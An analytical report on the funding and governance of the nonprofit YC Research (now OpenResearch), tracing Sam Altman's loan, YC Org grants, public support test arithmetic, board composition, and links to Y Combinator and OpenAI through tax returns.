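# YC Research: who paid for it and who controlled it

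## What YC Research was, and how a US charity is funded and governed

YC Research was a nonprofit research laboratory that Sam Altman announced in October 2015, while he was president of Y Combinator. Y Combinator is a startup accelerator that invests in hundreds of young companies a year and coaches their founders. The laboratory carried its name but was a separate corporation with charitable status. It has operated as OpenResearch since 2020, and Charity Navigator's *Open Research Lab Inc* lists it in San Francisco under its legal name and the tax number 81-0861414. Its stated mission there, which echoes the 2015 announcement, is to answer open-ended questions and develop technology that no one company should own.

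### The announcement of 7 October 2015

In *YC Research*, Altman (2015) argued that startups suit most innovation but are a poor fit for work that takes a very long time, questions with no clear end point, and technology that no single firm should own. As an analogy, he said technology startups are good at making a very efficient piston engine but are unlikely to pay for the open-ended work that leads to a jet engine. The new laboratory would do some of that work. It would begin with one research group, to be named within a month or two, and add others if the first went well. Altman wanted small groups and was content for a project to take 25 years.

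In the post, Altman wrote that he would "personally donate $10 million" to start, and that more money for specific groups would follow soon. He gave no timetable and did not mention a loan. The tax returns show how the money actually arrived. After Altman took questions on the forum Hacker News that month, VentureBeat reported a commitment of more than $100 million to the laboratory's projects.

The post now on Y Combinator's site differs from the one readers saw in 2015. An archived copy from February 2016, Y Combinator's *YC Research*, contains a promise to make any intellectual property available free to everyone. VentureBeat and The Next Web's *Y Combinator is launching a research lab for moonshot projects* (2015) both repeated this promise at the launch, which confirms that it was part of the original plan. In the archived copy, the researchers are also full-time employees of Y Combinator,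 with equity in Y Combinator as part of their pay and full access to its network. Y Combinator had removed all of this from the version it marked as updated on 13 February 2017. The sentence that came after the promise about intellectual property still begins "Because of the openness", although the promise itself is gone.

Y Combinator did not explain why it cut the sentences. It may have changed its policy or just corrected plans that had not worked out. The sentences still matter because they describe a closer tie than a shared name. People who work for a business and hold its equity have a stake in it, even if the laboratory they staff is a charity.

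Every version of the text included the same safeguard, that researchers would decide when to release their work and the laboratory would have a process for technology that could be dangerous. Altman did not describe the process.

### What followed

Two months later, on 11 December 2015, Y Combinator named OpenAI, a new artificial intelligence laboratory, as the first group "affiliated with" YC Research. The wording was looser than Altman's in October, when he spoke of groups that YC Research would start itself. OpenAI's launch announcement, which the Future of Life Institute (2015) published the same day, lists YC Research among the donors, with Altman, Elon Musk, Amazon Web Services and others who together had committed $1 billion. On that account, YC Research was one of OpenAI's funders, but not necessarily its operator.

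The laboratory then announced two projects of its own in 2016. On 27 January Altman announced a study of basic income, which is regular cash paid to people without conditions, and he published an update on 31 May. On 11 May, Altman (2016) introduced the Human Advancement Research Community in *HARC*. The group grew out of conversations with the computer scientist Alan Kay about how to invent future computing technologies. It started with 20 researchers, many of them from a design group at the software company SAP, and its partners were SAP and the Indian technology company Infosys. Patrick Scaglia, who had led similar long-term research efforts, was to chair the group, and Chris Clark was to run its operations along with those of the laboratory's other groups. So by the spring of 2016 YC Research had a payroll of some size, and it had corporate partners as well as a founder with money to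 give.

The laboratory took its new name early in 2020, according to the text of that year's tax return, which Impala's *Open Research Lab* reproduces. A note dated 5 June 2020 on the original post states that the laboratory was no longer affiliated with Y Combinator. The return also describes two active projects. The basic income team finished enrolling participants despite the pandemic and won several grants. Dynamicland, led by Bret Victor, one of HARC's principal investigators, continued developing a computing system called Realtalk.

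The cash study now dominates the organisation's public work. According to OpenResearch's *What would happen if we asked bigger questions?*, 3,000 people received monthly payments for three years. About a third of them got $1,000 a month, and the rest, the control group, got $50. The payments therefore came to roughly $36 million for the first group and $3.6 million for the second, before salaries and survey costs. Together that is about four times the gift Altman announced in 2015, although some of the money may not have passed through the laboratory's own accounts. OpenResearch is also releasing a public dataset, starting a study of cash and economic mobility in rural areas, and exploring whether access to AI tools, paired with education, can narrow the gap between those who benefit from AI and those who do not.

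### No owners, and a board in control

Both names refer to the same corporation, which is exempt from income tax under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code. Such a corporation has no shareholders or other owners, and its earnings may not flow to the people who run it. Its governing body, normally a board of directors, controls it. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, explains in *Form 990 Part VI* that many nonprofits also have members, who may hold governance rights, so it requires each charity to state whether it has members and what they may decide.

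A donation to a charity, however large, does not give the donor a vote on how it is run. Someone who gives $10 million controls the charity only if they sit on its board with enough allies, or have a right under its rules to appoint directors. A charity with a single funder is likely to care a great deal about what that funder thinks, but this is influence rather than legal control, and little of it appears in the paperwork.

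Tax law also divides 501(c)(3) organizations into private foundations and public charities. A private foundation typically gets its money from a few sources and is controlled by a family or small group, according to the IRS's *EO operational requirements*. A public charity has broader support and deals more with the public. Foundations face operating restrictions and special taxes because they are less open to public scrutiny. They must also disclose their donors. The law treats a new 501(c)(3) organization as a private foundation unless it requests and qualifies for public charity status.

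Some organizations, such as churches, schools and hospitals, qualify as public charities by their nature. A laboratory that studies basic income and programming languages is none of these, so its most natural route is to show that enough of its money comes from the public. This is difficult for a laboratory that starts with one rich founder's money.

### The public support test

The IRS's *Instructions for Schedule A (Form 990)* (2025) sets out the rules. A charity adds up its support over the current year and the four before it. It passes if at least one third came from government, the general public and other public charities. If the share is lower but at least 10%, it can still pass on "facts and circumstances", for instance by showing that it keeps up a genuine programme of public fundraising and that its board represents broad public interests.

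Under the public support test, gifts from any one private donor count as public support only up to 2% of the charity's total support. A donor's gifts are pooled with those of a spouse and of companies the donor controls. Public Counsel's *Public Support Test 2020* (2025) gives the example of a charity with $100,000 in total support, which can count only the first $2,000 from a donor. The cap generally does not apply to grants from government or from other publicly supported charities, which count in full.

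Genuine loans do not count as support in this calculation because they are not gifts. The IRS audit guide defines a gift as a payment made without adequate consideration, meaning that the giver receives nothing of equal value in return. A lender receives a promise of repayment. The Schedule A instructions let charities count forgiven government pandemic loans as contributions in the year of forgiveness, so a forgiven private loan would presumably also become a gift, subject to the 2% cap.

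A hypothetical example shows how much these distinctions can matter. Over five years, a charity receives $200,000 from 200 people who give $1,000 each. It also has one wealthy backer with $800,000 to offer.

| What happens | Total support | 2% cap | Public support | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The backer gives $800,000 | $1,000,000 | $20,000 | $220,000 | 22% |
| The backer gives $800,000, and another public charity grants $200,000 | $1,200,000 | $24,000 | $424,000 | 35% |
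| The backer lends $800,000 | $200,000 | $4,000 | $200,000 | 100% |

In the first case, the charity falls short of one-third and has to qualify on its facts and circumstances instead. In the second, the grant brings it above one-third. In the third, it passes easily, although it has had as much cash to spend as in the first. A large gift raises total support but adds almost nothing to the public part, while a loan counts toward neither. This doesn't show why any particular backer chose to lend, since there are ordinary reasons to do so, such as wanting to be repaid.

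For its first five tax years as a 501(c)(3) organization, a charity checks a box on its return instead of reporting its public support percentage, though the IRS advises it to keep its own record of the figures. A charity whose first tax year was 2015 would have to start reporting the percentage in its 2020 return.

### How to read a Form 990

Public charities above a modest size file Form 990 every year, and anyone may read it. The IRS's *Instructions for Form 990* (2025) set out the parts that matter here. (The laboratory's early returns followed earlier editions, which may differ in detail.)

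Revenue comes first, with contributions on their own lines, followed by expenses. The balance sheet lists what the charity owns and what it owes, and the difference is its net assets. Loans from directors, founders and other insiders have a separate line among the debts. Suppose a laboratory borrows $5 million from its founder, receives no gifts and spends $4 million on salaries. It has $1 million left in the bank and a debt of $5 million, so its net assets are minus $4 million. Its revenue for the year is zero, and the revenue page does not show that the founder paid for everything.

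The form also lists directors and officers. The list must include every director who served at any point in the year, paid or not, so it can be longer than the board was at year's end. Elsewhere on the form, the charity reports how many voting directors it had at the end of the year and how many of them were independent. A director, including a founder who funds a laboratory, may give any amount and still count as independent, unless that director was party to a transaction that belongs on Schedule L, the attachment for dealings with insiders.

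The IRS's *Instructions for Schedule L (Form 990)* (2023) require a charity to list on that schedule each loan to or from an insider that is still outstanding at the end of its tax year, whatever the size. For each loan, the charity gives the original amount, the balance with interest, and the purpose, and states whether any payment is overdue, whether the board approved the loan, and whether a written agreement exists. The charity does not have to list a loan that it repays within the same year, or a loan from another 501(c)(3) body, since the IRS does not treat such bodies as insiders for this purpose.

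A public charity reports the names of its large donors to the IRS on Schedule B, but the IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organizations returns and applications* confirms that the charity generally need not disclose them to anyone else. Schedule L also protects donors' names, listing a lender whose only connection to the charity is having donated as "substantial contributor". Directors and founders who lend are named. If a founder on the board gives $5 million, the public copy of the return does not identify the giver, but it would name the same person for lending that amount. Some gifts can still be traced through the giver's return, because a charity that makes grants reports the recipients.

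A charity's returns reveal more about who funded and ran it than about why they made their decisions. The "purpose" entry for a loan describes what the money was for and need not explain why the backer lent it instead of giving it. A charity has to state whether it kept minutes of its board meetings, but it does not have to attach them, and federal law does not generally require it to publish its bylaws or conflict-of-interest policy. The returns can therefore show that a director lent a certain sum and what the charity still owed at the end of each year, but not what the directors said to one another when they agreed to the loan.

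## How the money reached the laboratory

YC Research had two main sources of money in its first five years. YC Org, a separate grant-making charity at Y Combinator's address, gave it $6.5 million in 2016 and 2017. Altman lent it $14.1 million, apparently in stages between 2016 and 2020, and the loan stayed on its books until 2024. He had promised gifts in 2015, but direct gifts from him can have been only a small part of its income in those first five years.

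ProPublica, a nonprofit news organisation, publishes the main figures from each of the laboratory's returns:

| Year | Contributions | Expenses | Liabilities at year end | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $1,000,000 | $4,945,621 | $5,250,913 | −$3,935,989 |
| 2017 | $5,947,540 | $7,264,983 | $9,497,806 | −$5,164,952 |
| 2018 | $1,635,953 | $3,157,286 | $7,007,444 | −$6,456,319 |
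| 2019 | $1,726,811 | $4,594,590 | $10,158,035 | −$9,323,815 |
| 2020 | $4,136,044 | $6,627,171 | $15,093,776 | −$11,771,846 |
| 2021 | $10,135,056 | $2,967,624 | $14,598,344 | −$4,576,210 |
| 2022 | $161,118 | $3,576,723 | $14,737,436 | −$7,959,016 |
| 2023 (amended) | $762,115 | $4,768,396 | $15,031,516 | −$11,553,931 |
| 2024 | $18,164,914 | $3,802,696 | $32,235 | $2,941,527 |

Over the eight years to the end of 2023, the laboratory spent $37.9 million and received $25.5 million in contributions. Borrowing covered nearly all of the difference, so the laboratory's net assets were negative at the end of each year.

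The 2023 row comes from an amended return that Chris Clark, the laboratory's chief operating officer and one of its directors, signed on 30 January 2026. The IRS received the 2024 return on the same day, according to Grantable, a grant-search site. OpenResearch said in the amended return that it was changing its figures to match an independent audit. The original return, as reproduced on Siviq, a site that publishes the text of tax returns, listed contributions of only $178,797 and net assets of minus $12,233,255. Most of the change comes from grants that donors had promised but not yet paid. The original listed none, and the amended return lists $714,646. Total expenses changed by $11. The amended return also raises contributions for 2022 from $161,118 to $292,496, but the 2022 row above does not include this correction.

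### Grants from YC Org

YC Org raised money and passed it to other charities. Its 2016 return, also on Siviq, lists a grant of $1,000,000 to YC Research for general support. YC Research reported exactly that amount in contributions that year, so the grant was all the donated money it received. In 2017, according to Siviq's copy of that year's return, YC Org gave $5,527,500 of the laboratory's $5,947,540 in contributions. YC Org also spent about $50,000 of its own on the basic income study over the two years.

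The grants then dwindled. YC Org finished 2017 with less than $50,000. It described 2018 as a year of fewer grants, and its tax return on Siviq shows $699 of programme spending. Cause IQ, a database of nonprofits, lists it as receiving $10,000 in 2019.

Altman's $10 million could not all have come this way, because YC Org passed on only $6,527,500. For the public support test, a charity reports on its tax return how much of its private donors' money exceeded the 2% cap. In 2016 YC Org received $16,563,493, which puts the cap at $331,270, and it reported $837,460 above the cap. If YC Org calculated that excess correctly, a donor subject to the cap gave at most the cap plus the whole excess, about $1.17 million, so no such donor gave it $10 million that year.

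The 2017 figures allow for a larger donor. YC Org's excess for the two years together was $10,193,320, so by the same arithmetic one donor could have given as much as $10.8 million over the period, though the return does not identify one. Most of YC Org's money went to OpenAI, so a large gift in 2017 may have had nothing to do with YC Research.

The calculation also misses gifts made through donor-advised funds, a common way of giving that some wealthy people use. These funds are accounts at public charities from which donors recommend grants. The public charity legally makes the grant, so the cap does not apply and the gift would not appear in the excess.

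The same method works on the laboratory's own returns. For 2016 to 2020, the laboratory reported $2,037,972 in gifts above a cap of about $291,000 per donor, so no private donor gave it more than about $2.3 million directly in those five years. For Altman to have been the source of $10 million in gifts by the end of 2020, at least $7.7 million would have had to come through YC Org, a donor-advised fund or something similar. That seems unlikely, since contributions from all sources came to only $14.4 million over the period, but the returns do not rule it out.

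### The loan from Altman

Altman put more than $10 million into the laboratory as a loan. Schedule L of the laboratory's 2020 return names him as the lender and lists an original principal of $14,071,725 and a year-end balance of $14,395,166, including interest. The laboratory gave the loan's purpose as "Operations" and reported that the loan had board approval and a written agreement and was not in default. The 2023 return lists a loan with the same principal but identifies the lender only as "Board Member".

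The balance sheets make it possible to date the lending, at least roughly:

| Year | Owed to officers and directors at year end | Estimated new lending |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $5,223,285 | $5.2 million |
| 2017 | $6,008,339 | $0.7 million |
| 2018 | $7.0 million at most | $1.0 million at most |
| 2019 | $9,777,873 | $2.7 million or more |
| 2020 | $14,395,166 | $4.5 million |
| 2022 (restated) | $14,716,564 | None since 2020 |
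| 2023 | $14,863,376 | None |

The estimates are the rise in the balance minus the year's interest. The limits for 2018 come from that year's total liabilities. The lender isn't named on these balance sheets because loans from officers and directors are reported as a group. In 2020, however, Altman's loan was the only one in that group, and the laboratory reported it as one loan with one principal. The earlier lending was therefore very probably his too.

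On this reading, the first $5.2 million arrived in 2016, within about 15 months of the announcement. That year the laboratory borrowed more than five times as much as it received in gifts.

Total liabilities are a poor measure of the loan in 2017 because the return for that year includes an unexplained payroll liability of $3,469,875, about three quarters of the year's staff costs. The laboratory held $4.1 million in cash at the time. Both its assets and its liabilities fell sharply in 2018, which suggests that it paid the wages it owed.

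The terms were generous, with interest in 2023 of $146,812, about 1% of the principal. The balance grew by exactly that amount, so OpenResearch added the interest to the debt instead of paying it. That year it earned $163,071 on its investments and savings, more than the interest on the debt, even though the debt was several times as large as those holdings.

Money in a bank account is interchangeable, so the returns cannot show which dollars paid for what, but they do show what the laboratory was spending on when it borrowed. In 2016 staff costs were $3.4 million of its $4.9 million in expenses. Its return for that year describes work on programming languages, simulation systems and virtual reality, which were HARC's fields, and four of its best-paid employees were investigators with salaries of $167,000 to $267,000. So the early lending probably went largely to HARC. In 2018 wages for staff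 other than officers fell from $3.9 million to $1.2 million.

Altman lent the laboratory another $4.5 million in 2020, by which time it had only ten employees. Its largest expense that year was $3.6 million, listed only as "Research". It also granted $1 million to Trialspark Inc, a company rather than a charity, for "Operations". It had made one earlier grant while in debt, of $500,000 in 2017 to Watsi, a healthcare charity that YC Org also listed among the organisations it supported.

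### HARC's partners and the money of 2021

SAP and Infosys, the partners Altman named for HARC, cannot have donated money directly to the laboratory in 2016, because YC Org's grant accounts for all of that year's contributions. In 2017, donors other than YC Org gave a total of $420,040, including about $64,000 in shares and other property. The companies may have supported HARC through YC Org, or by providing staff and services, which a charity does not record as contributions on Form 990.

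Contributions were modest in 2018 and 2019, then rose to $4.1 million in 2020 and $10.1 million in 2021. The public returns omit the donors' names, but the 2% cap again limits who they could be. The laboratory reported $10.6 million above the cap for 2019 to 2023, compared with $2.0 million for 2016 to 2020. Contributions in 2022 and 2023 totaled only about $1.1 million, too little to explain the increase, so private donors must have given at least $7.5 million of the 2021 money.

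A single gift of $10 million would fit these figures and match the sum Altman promised in 2015. But a company or foundation might equally well choose a round $10 million, so the match is weak evidence that he was the donor.

This money kept the laboratory going for the next two years, when it raised little and spent $8.3 million. By 2023 it also had $152,240 in fees. These probably came from its work that year advising other groups running cash programmes and providing research on the economic effects of AI. None of its contributions in 2020 or 2023 came from government.

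### The cash study's payments

Most of the money paid to participants in the cash study cannot have gone through the laboratory's books. The payments to both groups came to $39.6 million, if every participant received every payment. The laboratory's total expenses from 2020 to 2023 were $17.9 million. Even if all of that had gone to participants, more than half of the payments would have had to come from elsewhere.

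The real share was probably much larger. The laboratory reported no grants to individuals in 2020 or 2023. The nearest entries in the amended 2023 return are $909,511 for "Survey Payments" and $1,650,038 for "Program Research". Even if both sums went entirely to participants, they would cover only about a fifth of the $13.2 million that a full year of payments would cost. OpenResearch also wrote in that return that it had won grants "to fund its components of this project", which implies that other organisations were responsible for the rest.

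Altman's loan therefore did not pay for most of the cash, although it may well have helped pay for the research around it. The 2020 and 2023 returns do not identify the organisation that paid the participants, or its donors. If OpenAI contributed, its money would be either among the gifts whose donors the laboratory may keep private or in another organisation's accounts.

### How the debt ended in 2024

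At the end of 2023, OpenResearch owed $14.9 million on the loan and had $2.7 million in cash and savings. A year later, its total liabilities were $32,235. ProPublica flags insider transactions in its summary for every year before 2024 but not for 2024, and Charity Navigator records no loans to or from officers.

The laboratory's savings were far too small to repay the debt, but its contributions in 2024 were $18,164,914, the highest in its history. Liabilities fell by $14,999,281 while total assets fell by only $503,823. Altman may have forgiven the loan, in which case the laboratory recorded the cancelled debt as a contribution and received no cash for it. Or donors may have given about $15 million in cash, which the laboratory used to repay him. A mixture of the two is also possible.

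Both routes produce the same year-end figures, so the yearly totals cannot show which one was used. Either way, about $3.3 million in contributions is left for ordinary purposes, close to the year's spending of $3.8 million. Forgiveness seems the simpler explanation, since it does not require new donors to give $15 million so that a charity could repay one of its directors. Confirming this inference would require the notes to the 2024 return or the audited accounts.

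If Altman forgave the loan, he ended up giving the laboratory at least $14 million, well over what he had promised, about nine years after the announcement. If the laboratory repaid him with other people's donations, he got his money back with interest, and he could have kept his promise only through gifts that the public returns do not attribute to him.

### The effect on the public support test

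None of Altman's loans counted in the public support test. The laboratory reported public support of 85% for the five years to 2020. More than half of that support was YC Org's $6.5 million, which counted in full because YC Org was a public charity.

By 2023 the five-year window no longer included YC Org's grants but did include the private donations of 2021. The original 2023 return reported public support of 33.98%, only about $107,000 above the one-third threshold. After the audit the figure was 37.22%.

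If Altman had given the same money instead of lending it, total support in 2020 would have roughly doubled to $28.6 million, with less than $0.6 million of his gifts counting as public. The public share would have been about 45%, and OpenResearch would still have passed the test comfortably. It would probably have failed in 2023, because between $7 million and $8 million of the lending took place in 2019 and 2020, inside the window for that year's test. As gifts, that money would have pushed public support below 30% of the total, assuming that only a few other donors exceeded the cap. OpenResearch would then have had to show that it qualified as a public charity on its facts and circumstances.

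The effect is not evidence of motive, since nobody could have known in 2016, when the lending began, what the mix of donors would be in 2021. If Altman did forgive the debt in 2024, the benefit would also have been temporary. Counting the forgiven amount as a gift would probably bring public support for 2020 to 2024 below one third, though it would remain well above the 10% minimum.

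## Who controlled the laboratory, and its ties to Y Combinator

A board of three or four people governed the laboratory from 2016 to at least 2023, and Altman sat on it throughout. According to the returns for 2016, 2017, 2019, 2020 and 2023, neither Y Combinator nor anyone else outside the board had a formal say in the laboratory's decisions. The laboratory shared more of its leadership with OpenAI than with Y Combinator, especially after Altman left the accelerator in 2019.

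### The board and what it could decide

The laboratory's directors and officers appear year by year on ProPublica. A companion page, ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, does the same for OpenAI's nonprofit, and several names appear on both:

| Person | Role at the laboratory | Posts at OpenAI's nonprofit |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Unpaid director, 2016–2024 | Director, 2016–2024; also president from 2018 and chief executive from 2021 |
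| Chris Clark | Chief operating officer and director, 2016–2024; unpaid from 2020 | Officer, 2016–2024; also a director in 2016 and 2017 |
| Patrick Scaglia | Unpaid director, 2016–2023 | None listed |
| Jonathan Levy | Unpaid secretary and treasurer, 2016, 2018 and 2019 | Secretary, 2016 and 2017 |
| David Lansky | Part-time general counsel, 2017–2022 | General counsel, 2017–2021 |
| Elizabeth Rhodes | Paid director, 2024; previously research director | None listed |

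The laboratory reported four voting directors in 2017 but named only three. Levy is not on the list, so he was probably the fourth.

Rhodes probably joined the board, or at least became an officer, in 2024, the year Scaglia's name disappeared. The laboratory reported $191,632 in executive pay for that year, which is exactly her salary and benefits, whereas in 2023 it had counted her among ordinary staff. Her new title is weaker evidence, because it could just be a shortening of her old one.

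Most directors worked few hours. In its 2020 return on Siviq, the laboratory reported that Altman worked five hours a week, Scaglia two and Clark 20. By 2023, the reported hours had fallen to one each for Altman and Scaglia and ten for Clark.

On the same return, the laboratory reported that it had no members or stockholders, that no outsider could appoint a director, and that the board's decisions didn't need anyone else's approval. It gave the same answers in 2016, 2017, 2019 and 2023. The directors therefore chose their own successors, and they could set officers' pay, borrow money, make grants and change the corporation's name without asking anyone.

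Altman could not outvote the other two directors on the three-member board, but he and Clark together could normally outvote Scaglia. The laboratory kept minutes of its board meetings but did not publish them, so there is no public evidence of how the directors voted or whether they ever disagreed.

Altman was also the laboratory's largest creditor, and at the end of every year from 2016 to 2023 it owed him more than its total assets. The debt may have given him influence beyond his vote, but how much depends on when he could demand repayment, which Schedule L does not record.

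### Ties to Y Combinator

From the start, the laboratory looked like a part of Y Combinator. Mattermark, a company that tracked startups, quoted an October 2015 press release that called Altman "President of YC Group" and included YC Research in the group. VentureBeat described the laboratory as part of the Y Combinator organisation. Ronson wrote in *Y Combinator Announces Ambitious Science Research Funding* that the accelerator would "build and fund" it. Altman was president of Y Combinator from 2014 to 2019, and for several of those years he also sat on the laboratory's board.

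YC Org, the charity that supplied most of the laboratory's early donations, was another link. Its 2016 return, on Siviq, lists an address in Mountain View, California, and a board of seven. Altman was chief executive, Clark was treasurer and Kate Courteau was secretary. The other directors were Kirsty Nathoo, who was also Y Combinator's chief financial officer, Grace Garey, Walker Williams and Dan Siroker. YC Org required recipients to account for how they used its money, but Altman and Clark sat on the boards of both YC Org and the laboratory.

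Cause IQ later lists Geoff Ralston, who succeeded Altman as Y Combinator's president, as president of YC Org. That suggests YC Org stayed with the accelerator when Altman left.

In a footnote to the original announcement, Altman explained why researchers were promised Y Combinator equity. He said they should be able to earn as much as they might at a large company or a startup, and that the equity was fairly low-risk because Y Combinator invested in hundreds of companies. The Next Web reported the offer the next day.

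There is no sign that the best-paid researchers received this equity. In its returns for 2016 and 2017, the laboratory reported that nobody on its list of directors, officers and top earners took part in an equity-based pay arrangement through it or a related organisation. It also reported that no unrelated organisation paid any of them for their work at the laboratory. If both answers are right, Y Combinator had not given these people equity for their research by the end of 2017, whether or not it counted as a related organisation. The answers do not cover lower-paid staff.

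In 2017, the laboratory paid some investigators well above their base salaries. Dan Ingalls received an extra $100,000, and Alex Warth and John Maloney each received an extra $50,000. These payments may have replaced the promised equity or been ordinary bonuses.

It is less clear who formally employed the staff. The 2016 return lists no employees but reports $3.4 million in staff costs and 13 people paid more than $100,000. In 2017 the laboratory reported 31 employees but said it had not filed the required employment tax returns. By 2019 it said it had. Y Combinator may have run the payroll at first, since the original plan was to make the researchers its employees. If so, the laboratory may have owed Y Combinator the $3.5 million "payroll liability" on its 2017 balance sheet, which would briefly have made the accelerator a large creditor.

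But an outside payroll company or careless form-filling could also explain these entries. In 2016 the laboratory reported issuing 34 certificates of gambling winnings, which were presumably its staff's wage statements entered in the wrong box.

The only document that names Y Combinator itself as a donor is *Introducing YC AI*, an undated draft on the document-sharing site Quip. The draft seems to be an early version of OpenAI's launch announcement, and it calls OpenAI "the first group in YC Research". It lists Y Combinator among the donors, who had together committed more than $100 million. Altman gave the same figure for the laboratory's projects in October 2015, so the two may refer to the same pledges. OpenAI's launch announcement that December named YC Research as a donor instead of Y Combinator.

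No public document shows that Y Combinator paid the laboratory, and a draft pledge to one planned group is not evidence that it did. Y Combinator could have given money through YC Org, whose donors' names are not public.

### The related organisation was OpenAI

In 2017 the laboratory paid Clark $150,000 and Lansky $52,019, and reported that they also received $187,500 and $173,397 from related organisations. That additional pay came from OpenAI, not Y Combinator. OpenAI's return lists the $187,500 and $173,397 as its own pay to the two men, and the smaller amounts as pay from related organisations. Clark's pay for 2016 matches in the same way. Both men split a 40-hour week evenly between the two nonprofits in 2017.

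For tax purposes, two charities can be related because the same people control both. Altman, Clark and Levy held posts at both nonprofits in 2016, which probably explains why they were labelled as related. By 2019, after Clark had left OpenAI's board and Levy no longer appeared on its list of officers, the laboratory reported no related organisations. Their leadership still overlapped. In 2020 the laboratory paid Clark nothing, while OpenAI and its related organisations paid him $352,538.

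### The separation of 2020

Y Combinator ended the affiliation in a note of 5 June 2020. It wrote that the laboratory's projects had been "operating independently for several years" and that Y Combinator was most useful when it worked directly with founders and researchers in its regular programme, where it would still support nonprofits. The laboratory changed its legal name from Y Combinator Research Inc. to Open Research Lab Inc. on 13 July, some months after the public rebranding.

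The claim that the laboratory had been independent for several years is plausible for its daily operations, since YC Org's large grants had ended in 2017 and the laboratory was filing its own employment taxes by 2019. The claim is less plausible for its leadership, because Altman was president of Y Combinator until the year before the note.

The separation barely changed who was in charge. Altman, Clark and Scaglia were directors both before and after it. Levy is listed as a director in the 2019 return but not in the 2020 return, and there is no explanation in either. Y Combinator had no recorded right to appoint directors that it could have given up. Altman apparently kept lending to the laboratory that year. By then two of its three directors were senior figures at OpenAI.

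The laboratory had no independent audit in 2016, 2017 or 2019, but it reported one for 2020 and another for 2023. This improvement in oversight dates from about the time of the split from Y Combinator, though nothing in the returns connects the two.

### Which directors were independent

The IRS's count of independent directors leaves out not only anyone with a Schedule L transaction, such as Altman's loan, but also anyone whom the charity or a related organisation employs for pay. The last column below applies those two rules to the facts in each return:

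| Year | Voting directors | Reported as independent | Most that could qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 2017 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 2019 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 2020 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 2023 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The count for the last three years therefore appears to be wrong. Altman did not qualify in any of them because his loan was outstanding, and Clark did not qualify in 2019 because the laboratory employed him. Clark could qualify in 2020 and 2023 only because the laboratory no longer treated OpenAI, which was paying him, as a related organization.

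The laboratory did not explain its figures. From 2019 on, they match the number of unpaid directors, so whoever filled in the form may have checked for salaries and overlooked the loan. The zeros for 2016 and 2017 look too low, since neither return shows a reason to exclude Levy or Scaglia. The amended 2023 return still lists all three directors as independent.

The laboratory also reported in each of these five years that its directors and officers had no family or business relationships with one another. The IRS generally considers two people to have a business relationship when one works for an organisation that the other helps to run. Clark worked for OpenAI while Altman was a director there, so it seems the laboratory should have reported a business relationship between them.

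These answers do not affect the laboratory's tax exemption, and the laboratory did disclose the loan. But someone who looked only at the count would conclude that no director had a financial stake in the laboratory, when one was owed more than $14 million.

The laboratory had a conflict-of-interest policy that required directors and officers to disclose their interests every year. It reported that the treasurer and the chief operating officer reminded them of the policy. It gave the same description in 2020 and 2023, although its returns for those years list no treasurer. That left Clark, who was also a director, to remind them.

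The board approved Altman's loan, but the returns do not record whether he abstained. If he abstained in 2020, the decision was left to Scaglia and to Clark, who held a post at OpenAI while Altman was its president.

### The grant to TrialSpark

In 2020 the laboratory gave $1,000,000 to Trialspark Inc, which runs clinical trials, for "Operations". The grant was about 15% of the laboratory's spending that year, and almost as much as the laboratory spent on staff. The return's description of the year's work covers the cash study and Dynamicland but does not mention the grant or clinical trials.

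A charity may fund a company if the money serves a charitable purpose. The laboratory made the grant in the first year of the pandemic, when clinical trials were of obvious public interest, but it did not give that as the reason. It reported that it kept records to support the grant and its choice of recipient.

The laboratory also reported that it made no grants to insiders, their relatives or companies in which they held more than 35%. If that is accurate, neither Altman nor any other director held more than 35% of TrialSpark. The return does not show whether any director held a smaller stake, because that would not have changed the laboratory's answer.

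### Access to governance documents

Until at least the 2020 return, which Clark signed in November 2021, the laboratory stated that its governing documents, conflict-of-interest policy and financial statements were "available upon request". In the amended 2023 return, it offered the public nothing beyond what the law requires.

OpenAI made a similar change. Since its founding, it had promised in its tax returns that anyone could see its governing documents, financial statements and conflict-of-interest rules. When the magazine WIRED asked for them in December 2023, OpenAI replied that its policy had changed and supplied only a financial statement that left out most of its operations, according to an excerpt in RightsTech's *OpenAI Quietly Scrapped a Promise to Disclose Key Documents to the Public* (2024). OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix told WIRED that the company followed industry standards,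 which since 2022 had meant "not publicly distributing additional internal documents", according to a longer excerpt on OODA Loop.

The laboratory's wording changed after November 2021, so the two changes may have come close together. Altman and Clark held senior posts at both organisations, but there is no public evidence of a joint decision. It is also not known whether OpenResearch has refused a request. Its current wording does not require it to release its bylaws, its conflict-of-interest policy or its loan agreement with Altman. These documents are the most likely to show whether Altman had to abstain from votes on his own loan and when he could have demanded repayment.

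## How it compares with OpenAI's original nonprofit

OpenAI was always legally separate from YC Research. Its founders set it up in December 2015 as OpenAI Inc., a Delaware charity with its own tax number, 81-0861541. In its 2016 tax return, which Siviq reproduces, OpenAI reported that no outside body could appoint its directors or overrule their decisions. YC Research therefore had no formal control over the group that Y Combinator had presented as its first affiliate.

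OpenAI also reported that it had no members. That is hard to reconcile with a later motion for summary judgment, in which OpenAI (2025) described Elon Musk as both a director and a member until February 2018. YC Research has no role in either account.

### What the affiliation meant in practice

YC Research and OpenAI's nonprofit shared leaders and an administrator, Chris Clark, and both raised money through a third charity, YC Org. Clark also kept the books of OpenAI and YC Org. Those two charities used identical words to describe how they reviewed their tax returns. YC Org's description mentions a chief operating officer, although YC Org listed no such post, so someone probably prepared both returns from one template.

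If OpenAI and YC Research ever shared an office, it was not for long. ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*, an Associated Press report on OpenAI's application for tax exemption, places the new charity in Mountain View, where YC Org had its address. By the time OpenAI filed its 2016 return, it was in San Francisco and YC Research was in Oakland. Y Combinator announced the affiliation in only two sentences, one of which referred readers to OpenAI's own announcement.

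YC Research was listed among OpenAI's launch donors, but it seems to have given OpenAI nothing in the first two years. In its California charity registration, OpenAI dated its first assets to 7 January 2016, which rules out a gift in 2015. All the contributions OpenAI received in 2016 came from YC Org and Altman, and YC Research's only grant in 2017 went to Watsi. Perhaps the pledge in YC Research's name referred to money that YC Org later supplied.

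### YC Org's grants and the donors behind them

YC Org gave OpenAI $10,000,000 in 2016 and $16,028,500 in 2017, both for general support. Together, the two grants were about four times what YC Org gave YC Research, and 55% of all donations OpenAI received in those two years.

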